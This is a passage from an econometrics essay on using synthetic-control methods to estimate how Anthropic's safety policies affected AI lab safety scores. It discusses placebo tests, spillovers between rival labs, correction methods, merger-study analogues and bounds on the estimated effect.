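With three earlier dates, the 95th percentile is the largest of the three errors. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the newest of four errors is the largest one time in four. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent therefore has an actual rate of 25 percent. With $T_0$ earlier dates the rate is 1/($T_0$ + 1), so reaching 5 percent requires 19 earlier dates. At two editions a year, the AI Safety Index would publish its nineteenth edition around the end of 2033. Twelve quarterly scores reconstructed from old documents would lower the rate to 1/13, or about 8 percent.

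*An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (2017) proves that, when exchangeability holds, a closely related test has the correct rate of false alarms even with little data and a badly wrong model. For short series, it stresses fitting the weights on the assumption that the treatment had no effect, which means including the dates after treatment in the fit.

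The labs' errors don't look exchangeable, though. OpenAI's distance behind Anthropic shrank with every edition before the rewrite. The distance after the rewrite is only the third largest of the four, which gives a p-value of 0.75, but that mostly reflects OpenAI catching up in 2025. If the gap had been widening steadily instead, it would have been largest at the latest edition, and the test result would have looked like an effect of the rewrite.

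Errors from the dates used to fit the weights are also too small, because the weights are chosen to minimize them. In *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, Spruk (2026) simulated the common practice of estimating noise from those errors. The resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 82 percent of the time.

Spruk proposes fitting the weights on early dates and measuring the noise on later ones. This requires at least three later dates, and with only three the margin of error is 12.7 standard errors instead of the usual two or so. For the rewrite, those three dates would use up all three editions and leave none for fitting the weights. The researcher also needs a limit on how far Anthropic could have drifted from its blend without the treatment. Taking this limit from the placebo labs lowers the guaranteed coverage by up to 1/(*J* + 1), where *J* is the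 number of rivals. With five rivals, a 95 percent interval is therefore guaranteed only about 78 percent coverage.

Spruk also suggests reporting how sharply the gap's trend could have changed without the treatment before the interval includes zero. The West German result holds even with a sharper change than any placebo country shows, while the Californian result fails with a smaller change than most placebo states show. This figure would be more informative about an AI lab than a p-value that can't reach 0.05, but it requires more dates than the safety indexes have.

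### Moving the date back

Another check is to pretend that the treatment came earlier and see whether an effect appears before the real one. Abadie reports this check for West Germany, with reunification moved back to 1980. The blend still tracked West Germany's GDP per head closely through the 1980s, and a gap opened only around 1990, even though the method used no information about the real date.

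Backdating the policy change to check for a false effect is impossible for Anthropic's 2023 policy, because there is no earlier data series. It is barely possible for the 2026 rewrite. Moving the rewrite back to autumn 2025 leaves two editions for fitting and the December 2025 edition for testing the prediction. A blend of 53 percent OpenAI and 47 percent Google DeepMind matches Anthropic's rise between the first two editions exactly, but gives a false effect of −0.23 points in December. A blend of 90 percent xAI and 10 percent OpenAI matches the rise equally well and is off by only 0.06 points in December.

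The check is useful because it gives a reason to reject the first blend. But the blend that passed is almost entirely xAI, whose score fell sharply in the next edition. One good prediction over five months gives little of the reassurance that ten years of good predictions would.

### Leaving out one donor at a time

Abadie also recommends dropping each donor that has weight, one at a time, and refitting to see whether the conclusion holds. In the West German study, every refit still showed a loss from reunification. A study of Anthropic's 2023 policy with Cohere as its only donor couldn't use this check, because dropping Cohere would leave no donor to compare Anthropic with.

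The check works for the rewrite, and the result fails it. One blend of xAI, Meta and OpenAI matches Anthropic's earlier changes exactly and gives an estimated effect of +0.13. Without xAI, the best blend is 82 percent Meta and 18 percent OpenAI. It fits every earlier edition to within 0.03 points but gives an estimated effect of −0.20. When dropping a donor changes the estimate but barely affects the earlier fit, Abadie advises checking whether something unusual happened to that donor. Here, the unusual events are xAI's collapse and its failure to return the survey.

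Dropping one donor at a time is a weaker check against spillovers. If Anthropic had influenced only one donor, dropping that donor would move the estimate. But if it had raised every rival's score by the same 6 points, the estimate would stay 6 points too low whichever donor the researcher dropped, and the researcher could mistake the agreement between versions for evidence that the estimate was right.

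### Publishing the weights in advance

Publishing the weights before the later scores exist is the easiest of these checks to use for AI labs. It needs no more rivals or dates, and it would stop a researcher from reporting only the +0.13 or only the −0.20.

A researcher can no longer do this for the rewrite's effect on the July 2026 scores, but still can for the effect of Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to admit outside evaluators, because the newest edition of the index came out before the pledge. The researcher would have to exclude OpenAI, which made the same pledge within a day. That leaves four rivals with scores in all four editions, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/5 across labs and 1/5 across dates.

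Along with the weights, the researcher should commit in advance to an outcome, a treatment date, a list of donors, and a rule for what happens if a company merges, skips the survey or faces new indicators. Otherwise, the researcher could still choose a convenient answer after seeing the scores. Even a complete plan would only show that nobody had picked the result afterwards. If the chosen donors had responded to Anthropic, publishing the weights in advance wouldn't remove the resulting bias.

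## Corrections and donors from outside the rivalry

A researcher can try to correct for the rivals' responses to Anthropic or look for donors that had no reason to respond. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, mostly for studies of countries, states and cities, which have far more units and dates than studies of AI labs.

### Dropping the affected donors

The simplest correction is to drop every donor that might have responded to the treatment. This works if the researcher knows which donors those are and the remaining donors can still match the treated unit.

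Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, show how dropping an affected donor can worsen the fit in the West German study. Without Austria, the typical error before reunification rises from 119 to 261 dollars per person. The estimated loss from reunification is also about 42 percent larger, on average, than when they keep Austria and correct for its response. The true loss is unknown, but the worse fit is a reason to distrust the larger estimate. They still recommend dropping affected donors that had little weight, or whose absence barely changes the fit. As a rough guide, they call two fits comparable if their errors differ by less than 25 percent.

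A researcher can also keep donors that the treatment may have affected but give them less weight. Fernández-Morales, Oganisian and Lee (2025), in *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators*, do this for Philadelphia's 2017 tax on sweetened drinks, which led some residents to shop outside the city. They score each comparison area on how closely it resembles Philadelphia and how far away it is, then shrink the weights of low-scoring areas towards zero. The researcher decides how much similarity and distance each count. Baltimore is a good donor because it resembles Philadelphia but is too far away for much cross-border shopping.

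No AI developer seems to be both similar to Anthropic and unaffected by it, because those least exposed to Anthropic tend to be small or to have a different business. For the 2023 policy, excluding every developer it may have affected leaves only Cohere as a donor.

### Estimating the responses and removing them

Di Stefano and Mellace's own correction keeps the affected donors and estimates how each one responded. The researcher builds a blend for the treated lab as usual, then builds one for each affected rival, with the treated lab among its donors. With one affected rival, and ignoring errors in the fit, the two estimates are

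$$\hat\theta = \theta - w\gamma, \qquad \hat\gamma = \gamma - l\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true effect on the lab and $\gamma$ the true spillover on the rival. The rival has weight *w* in the lab's blend, and the lab has weight *l* in the rival's. These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\theta = \frac{\hat\theta + w\hat\gamma}{1 - wl}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy raises the lab's score by 15 points and a rival's by 10, and that *w* is 0.5 and *l* is 0.4. The standard method would estimate effects of 10 for the lab and 4 for the rival. Putting these into the formula gives (10 + 2)/0.8 = 15, the correct effect for the lab. Each additional affected rival adds one equation.

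The method also works when an affected rival has adopted a treatment of its own, because it estimates the rival's total departure from its untreated path. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore stay in a study of Anthropic's 2023 policy after they published their own frameworks, which is an advantage over dropping them.

But the method needs a good match for every affected rival as well as for Anthropic, and it magnifies errors in those matches by 1/(1 − *wl*). For West Germany and Austria, the factor is only 1.16, and Di Stefano and Mellace consider the full correction safe below about 1.25. If two labs each had a weight of 0.9 in the other's blend, the factor would be 5.3, and errors of one point in both blends could put the corrected estimate off by 10 points. When the factor is large, Di Stefano and Mellace suggest building the rival's blend from pure donors only, which avoids the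 division but may give a worse match.

Cao and Dowd use the full set of blends from their earlier equations, one for each unit, and allow a constant gap between each unit and its blend. They then look for the list of effects that best explains the gaps after the treatment:

$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( (Y_i - \alpha_i) - a_i - \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}\,(Y_j - \alpha_j) \right)^2$$

The constant $a_i$ is unit *i*'s usual gap, and the weights $b_{ij}$ are the same as before. The researcher fixes the effects on the pure donors at zero and lets the other effects take any value. When there are several pure donors, including their gaps gives more equations than unknowns, so errors in individual blends affect the estimates less.

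The correction assumes that the list of pure donors is correct, that the errors behave the same way before and after the treatment, and that the pre-period is long enough to estimate every blend. Cao and Dowd advise treating any doubtful unit as affected. They also test the list by checking whether the gaps left over are larger than usual. Large gaps are evidence against the list, but small ones don't confirm it. With only one pure donor and connected blends, no gaps are left over, so the test can't detect a mistake.

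### Why the counterfactual comes from pure donors

If the affected donors are dropped, the counterfactual is built only from the unaffected ones. The two more elaborate corrections keep the affected donors in their equations, but their counterfactuals also ultimately rest on the unaffected donors.

To see why, suppose the rival in the last example had scored 10 points higher after the policy. The standard estimate for the lab would fall by 5 points, and the estimate for the rival would rise by 10. The formula adds half of the rival's estimate to the lab's, so the two changes cancel and the corrected effect is still 15. Because the rival's spillover may take any value, its later score can only help to estimate that spillover, not what would have happened to the lab without the policy. Di Stefano and Mellace point out that any method allowing arbitrary effects on some units must have this property.

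The affected donors' earlier history still helps by influencing how the method combines the pure donors. For West Germany, the inclusive method and the method that drops Austria use the same 15 other countries, but the inclusive method's implied blend has a typical error of 139 dollars in the earlier period, compared with 261 for the other. The errors can differ this much because the usual search for weights matches predictors such as trade and schooling, so it doesn't necessarily find the blend that follows GDP most closely.

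When there is only one pure donor, its weight has to be one, so all the corrections give the same answer as comparing the lab directly with that donor. The comparison is in changes if the method allows a constant gap, and in levels otherwise. For Anthropic's 2023 policy, a researcher could add OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to the equations and still be comparing Anthropic with Cohere.

The inclusive method can go badly wrong on the AI Safety Index. Suppose a researcher studying Anthropic's 2026 rewrite assumes that OpenAI was the only rival affected. In the blends from the placebo test, Anthropic's synthetic control is OpenAI alone, and OpenAI's is 63 percent Anthropic and 37 percent Meta, so the method magnifies errors 2.7 times. It turns the uncorrected estimate of +0.38 points into +1.34, which is Anthropic's July 2026 score minus Meta's. Anthropic already led Meta by 1.57 points before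 the rewrite, so the apparent effect is an earlier lead that had shrunk.

### The price of a pure donor pool

Cao and Dowd ran a simulation to find out how much accuracy a researcher loses when the pure donors don't resemble the treated unit. It has one treated unit, 13 exposed units and 37 pure donors, with 50 periods before the treatment and one after. The treatment raises the treated unit's outcome by 5 and each exposed unit's by 3. The exposed units respond to common shocks in almost the same way as the treated unit, while the pure donors start out identical to it and become steadily less like it.

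The next table gives the typical error in the estimated effect over 5,000 repetitions. A distance of 0 means the pure donors respond to common shocks exactly as the treated unit does.

| Method | Distance 0 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.6 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the exposed units | 1.10 | 1.41 | 2.52 | 3.81 |
| Inclusive synthetic control | 1.09 | 1.43 | 2.92 | 4.64 |
| Cao and Dowd's estimator | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

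When the pure donors are good matches, Cao and Dowd's estimator is slightly worse than dropping the exposed units. At the greatest distance, however, dropping them gives a typical error of 3.81, about three quarters of the true effect, while the error of Cao and Dowd's estimator rises only to 1.48. With the pure-donor method, the placebo test detects the effect of 5 in 99 percent of cases at distance 0 but in only 20 percent at distance 1, where Cao and Dowd's test still detects it in 92 percent.

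Cao and Dowd's estimator does better because the weights it implies for the pure donors can be negative, so its estimates can fall outside the donors' convex hull. The other two methods in the table only average. Negative weights alone aren't enough, since an ordinary regression on the pure donors also allows them, and its error starts at 2.16 and rises to 2.42. Cao and Dowd's weights are steadier because they come from blends whose own weights can't be negative.

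The simulation is probably a fair guide for a study of American states, but not much of one for a study of AI labs. In the simulation, the researcher knows exactly which 13 units are exposed and has 37 others to work with. With one pure donor, the methods can't differ, so the advantage in the last row disappears. An AI lab's pre-period also covers only three editions of an index, while the simulation's covers 50 dates.

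### Forecasting what each donor would have done

All of these methods need a list of affected donors. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, try to find them from the data. They use data from before the treatment to estimate how each donor's outcome depends on all the donors' outcomes one date earlier. They then forecast each donor's first outcome after the treatment, with a range that should contain, say, 80 percent of outcomes. If the actual outcome falls outside the range, they drop the donor.

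A forecast could fail because of a spillover or a common shock, but the method assumes it was a spillover. Suppose a new law raises the share of safety tests that every lab completes by 8 percentage points in the same month that Anthropic adopts a policy. The forecasts fail for all the rivals, so the researcher drops the donors that show the law's effect. Wrongly dropping a donor does no harm if the remaining ones still reflect all the common shocks, but with only a handful of AI developers, they may not.

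The method is at least as likely to make the opposite mistake and accept a donor that the treatment affected. It tests donors on the first date after the treatment, so it would accept a rival that needed a year to copy Anthropic's policy. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee suggest averaging over longer periods to catch delayed responses, but acknowledge that this gives the common shocks more time to change. For Anthropic's 2023 policy, a longer period would soon include the British safety summit and OpenAI's board crisis.

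The data on AI labs also cover too few dates for the forecasts. For the 2026 rewrite, the AI Safety Index provides only two pairs of consecutive editions for estimating five slopes per rival. Even with plenty of data, an 80 percent range would exclude one unaffected donor in five by chance.

### Trusting the majority

Robust regression, a kind of regression that outliers barely influence, offers another way to do without a list. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference*, start by estimating from the pre-period how strongly each unit responds to the common shocks. They then calculate how much each unit's average outcome changed after the treatment:

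$$D_i = \mu_i\,\Delta\lambda + \bar\alpha_i$$

The first term is what the common shocks contributed, and the second is the unit's average effect, which is zero for unaffected units. If most units are unaffected, most of the changes follow the pattern of the first term. The method finds the pattern that best fits the closest half or so of the units and treats units far from it as affected. In one application, He and colleagues found, without assuming in advance which countries were affected, that moving the US embassy from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem affected conflict in Jordan.

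When there are few units, the method requires at least ⌊*N*/2⌋ + *r* of them to be unaffected, where *N* is the number of units and *r* is the number of kinds of common shock. For Anthropic and the eight rivals in the candidate donor pool, five of the nine labs must be unaffected if there is one kind of shock. With four kinds, which is a low count for AI labs, all eight rivals must be unaffected, so the method allows no spillovers from Anthropic's policy.

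It also needs a long record after the treatment and, as a rule of thumb, at least five times as many dates before it as there are units. For nine developers that means 45 dates, or more than 22 years of an index that appears twice a year.

A successful "race to the top" would break the majority condition and might go unnoticed. Suppose Anthropic improves by 10 points, seven rivals respond by improving 6 points each, Cohere stays the same, and common shocks move every lab equally. Because most labs improved by 6 points, the method treats those 6 points as a common shock. It estimates that Anthropic gained 4 points and that Cohere, the only pure donor, lost 6. He and colleagues suggest suspecting a violation when too many labs show significant effects, which here means more than four, but only two would appear to be affected.

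A version for large numbers of units works even when the period after the treatment is short. It allows large spillovers on a small fraction of the units and weak ones on many others. Researchers could use it to study the thousands of companies that buy AI services, but not frontier developers, because there are far too few of them. Adding hundreds of small start-ups would provide enough units, but the method would then require start-ups and frontier labs to respond to the same underlying shocks.

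### Assuming how effects spread

The alternative to finding pure donors is to assume how effects spread, as Sakaguchi and Tagawa did for the tobacco law by linking neighbouring states. They also used their model, which did not require any country to be unaffected, to estimate that the 2011 division of Sudan reduced GDP per head in the two Sudans by 9.5 percent, with further losses in economies linked to them, including Egypt and Kenya.

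For AI labs, the main weakness is that the model takes the strength of the links from the years before the treatment. If rivals had paid little attention to Anthropic's safety practices until it published its policy, the model would predict almost no response to the policy, whatever they actually did. The model also includes only influence that passes through the outcome itself, so it would leave out a rival that adopted new tests after reading Anthropic's policy but before Anthropic's own testing had changed.

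### Academic and non-profit developers

Since the corrections depend on pure donors or on strong assumptions, it would help to find donors that don't compete with Anthropic. Universities and non-profits build language models too. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. An international collaboration of researchers released BLOOM, a much larger model, that July. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has released its OLMo models since 2024.

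These groups don't lose customers when Anthropic releases a better model, so they have less reason to change their release dates. That might make them useful for studying outcomes such as training-data disclosure, but openness is part of their purpose, so their disclosure is already close to complete and has little room to rise. Most of their models have also been too weak to need the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires. Groups with only such models can't be used to estimate how much testing Anthropic would have done without a policy.

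Donors from outside the rivalry aren't entirely free of the labs' influence either. In 2022, Anthropic published a large set of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, and many academic and open-source developers trained models on it. This influence came through research rather than competition.

### Earlier labs shifted in time

A researcher could compare labs at the same age instead of on the same date. Anthropic was a little under three years old when it published its 2023 policy, and OpenAI reached that age in 2018. This is the only kind of donor for which the dates alone rule out interference, since OpenAI in 2018 can't have reacted to a company founded in 2021.

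Unfortunately, the common shocks also follow the calendar. If the earlier labs are shifted by *s* years, then even a blend with exactly the right traits misses the lab's untreated outcome by

$$(\delta_t - \delta_{t-s}) + (\lambda_t - \lambda_{t-s})\,\mu_1$$

leaving aside noise and the effects of observed traits. In an ordinary synthetic control these differences are zero, because the lab and its donors share the same dates. With OpenAI in 2018, they include the launch of ChatGPT, the safety summits and several hundred billion dollars of investment. None of these had happened by then, and each could have changed how much safety testing a lab does.

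In any case, OpenAI at that age is a poor stand-in for a lab without Anthropic's motive, because several of Anthropic's future founders worked there and it had just published its safety-minded charter. DeepMind, founded in 2010, sold itself to Google before it turned four. Labs shifted in time might still be useful for studying outcomes that depend mostly on a company's age, such as when a start-up first hires a security team.

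### Firms in other industries

Drug companies and aircraft makers have little reason to react to Anthropic's safety policy. Researchers could score them on a scale similar to the one for AI labs, because Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria for AI labs from aviation and similar industries. But regulators have for decades required those industries to test their products. A synthetic control built from aircraft makers would reflect changes in aviation law and none of the changes affecting AI.

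Donors from a neighbouring field work better when the outcome means the same thing in both fields. *The De-democratization of AI* was able to use other computer science conferences as donors because they publish the same kind of papers from many of the same institutions. For Anthropic, software start-ups that depend on investors might be reasonable donors when the outcome is staff turnover or the terms on which it raises money. Cloud providers and chip makers would not be, since Anthropic is one of their large customers. It is hard to think of any industry that could serve as a donor when the outcome is the share of dangerous-capability tests finished before release.

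### Products and policies as units

A researcher could also compare products instead of companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy reserves for more dangerous models, and released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without them. The models would be the units, the safeguards would be the treatment, and models without the safeguards would be the donors. The outcome could be how often each model helps with a request about biological weapons. There are dozens of AI models, and researchers can retest old ones under the same conditions, which solves much of the measurement problem.

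But interference is likely to be stronger within a company than between companies, because the same people work on both models and a filter built for one can soon protect the other. Leaving out Anthropic's other models avoids this but brings back the problem of interference between rivals. The comparison would also estimate a safeguard's effect on a model, a much narrower question than whether Anthropic makes the industry safer.

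A study could also use areas of risk as units and compare the areas a policy covers with those it leaves out. Suppose a lab responds to its policy by moving 10 testers from election misinformation, which the policy leaves out, to biological weapons, which it covers. The covered area gains 10 testers and the other loses 10, so the comparison gives an effect of 20, even though the lab has the same number of testers as before.

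### What merger studies found

Economists who study mergers have argued about contaminated donors for years. To find out whether a merger raised prices, they need to know what the merging firms would have charged without it. Using rivals as controls can hide some of the increase, because when the merged firm raises its prices, its rivals gain customers and can usually raise theirs too. Rivals are still tempting controls because they buy the same ingredients and sell to the same customers.

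Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken (2010) studied five mergers between makers of consumer products, including motor oil and breakfast cereal. They compared the merging brands with supermarkets' own-label products, which have similar costs but may respond less to the big brands' prices. Four of the five mergers raised prices, typically by 3 to 7 percent. If own-label prices also rose in response, the true effects would be larger than these estimates.

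Miller and Coors combined their American beer businesses in 2008. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg (2017) found that the two brewers' prices then rose by about 6 percent compared with imported beers such as Corona and Heineken. But the prices of Budweiser and its sister brands, which belonged to their closest rival, rose by about as much, so using those brands as the control would have made the merger appear to have almost no effect on prices.

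Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2015) also studied this merger, comparing cities where it increased concentration a lot with cities where the increase was smaller. They found that greater concentration raised prices by about 2 percent on average, and that savings on shipping offset almost all of this. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a comparison between cities can't detect a price rise that happened everywhere. An analysis that compares AI developers by their exposure to Anthropic would likewise miss any effect that all of them shared.

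Merger economists have also used distance to measure the effect on rivals. When the oil company ARCO took over the independent Thrifty petrol stations in southern California in 1997, Justine Hastings (2004) compared competing stations within a mile of a Thrifty with stations farther away. Prices rose by about 5 cents a gallon more at the nearby stations. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission later tried to reproduce the result with different price data and found little or no effect. The estimate therefore depended on the price data, even with hundreds of stations and a clear idea of which were exposed to the merger.

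The usual defence of rivals as controls doesn't carry over from prices to safety. It holds that rivals change their prices in the same direction as the merged firm but by less, so the estimate is at worst too small. With safety, rivals might become more careless if they think a competitor is handling it, and the estimate would then be too large. Distant cities can't serve as controls either, since frontier developers sell largely the same models around the world. The closest equivalent to imported beer as a control is probably a developer that sells to different customers, such as Cohere or Mistral, but both have the weaknesses already described.

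### Bounds on the effect

A researcher who can't find pure donors can still ask how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose that no spillover on any donor, in either direction, exceeds *M* points. The weights add up to one, so the bias can't exceed *M* either:

$$\hat\alpha_1 - M \;\le\; \alpha_1 \;\le\; \hat\alpha_1 + M$$

In the example with three rivals, the standard estimate was 11.5. If no spillover exceeds 10 points, the true effect is between 1.5 and 21.5, provided the blend would have matched the lab exactly without the policy. If the blend might have missed by up to 3 points, the range becomes −1.5 to 24.5, and the researcher can no longer say whether the policy helped.

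More detailed knowledge gives a narrower range. The weights in that example were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the policy moved the first rival by at most 10 points, the second by at most 5 and the third not at all, the bias is at most 6.5 points and the effect is between 5 and 18. If the researcher knows that the policy could only have improved the rivals, by up to 10 points each, the effect is between 11.5 and 21.5. Critics who think the policy made rivals careless would reject that assumption.

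Cao and Dowd calculate how large an overlooked spillover would have to be to account for an entire estimate. For California's tobacco law, their corrected estimate of the effect in 1990 was +3.72 packs per head. If the true effect was zero, a spillover of 17.07 packs in the most influential of the states they assumed were unaffected would be enough to produce this estimate. By the same proportion, it would take an overlooked spillover of about 87 packs to account for the reduction of 18.96 packs in 1999. That is more than three times the largest spillover they estimated for Nevada, so the 1999 result is much safer. They also found that dropping the affected states increased the possible bias, because it concentrated the weight on fewer donors.

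The estimates for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite are much more fragile. One blend gave an effect of +0.13 points on the AI Safety Index. A cap of 0.2 points, less than the difference between a B and a B+, widens this to a range from −0.07 to +0.33.

The cap on spillover has to come from evidence about what rivals would have done without Anthropic, because how much they actually changed is not enough to set it. A rival whose score stayed the same might otherwise have fallen by 10 points, in which case the spillover was 10 points. The limits of the scale can cap the spillover in one direction. xAI scored 0.65 in July 2026, and no score can be below zero, so Anthropic can't have raised xAI's score by more than 0.65. Similarly, if a rival finishes 92 percent of its safety tests, Anthropic can't have lowered that share by more than 8 percentage points.

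Timing can justify a tighter cap. If a rival needs six months to hire testers and build new tests, it can't have responded much in the first two months after Anthropic's policy. A researcher could limit the analysis to those two months, though Anthropic's own conduct may not have changed much by then either. Earlier episodes are weaker evidence. Even if a rival had never changed its testing by more than 5 points after another lab's announcement, its response to Anthropic's policy could have exceeded a cap of 10.

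The best evidence would probably be a rival's own plans from just before the treatment. Suppose OpenAI had approved a budget in August 2023 for finishing 60 percent of its safety tests, and then finished 66 percent. Anthropic's policy could explain at most the extra 6 points, unless OpenAI would otherwise have fallen short of its plan. A few such plans might narrow the range of possible effects more than another decade of safety grades.
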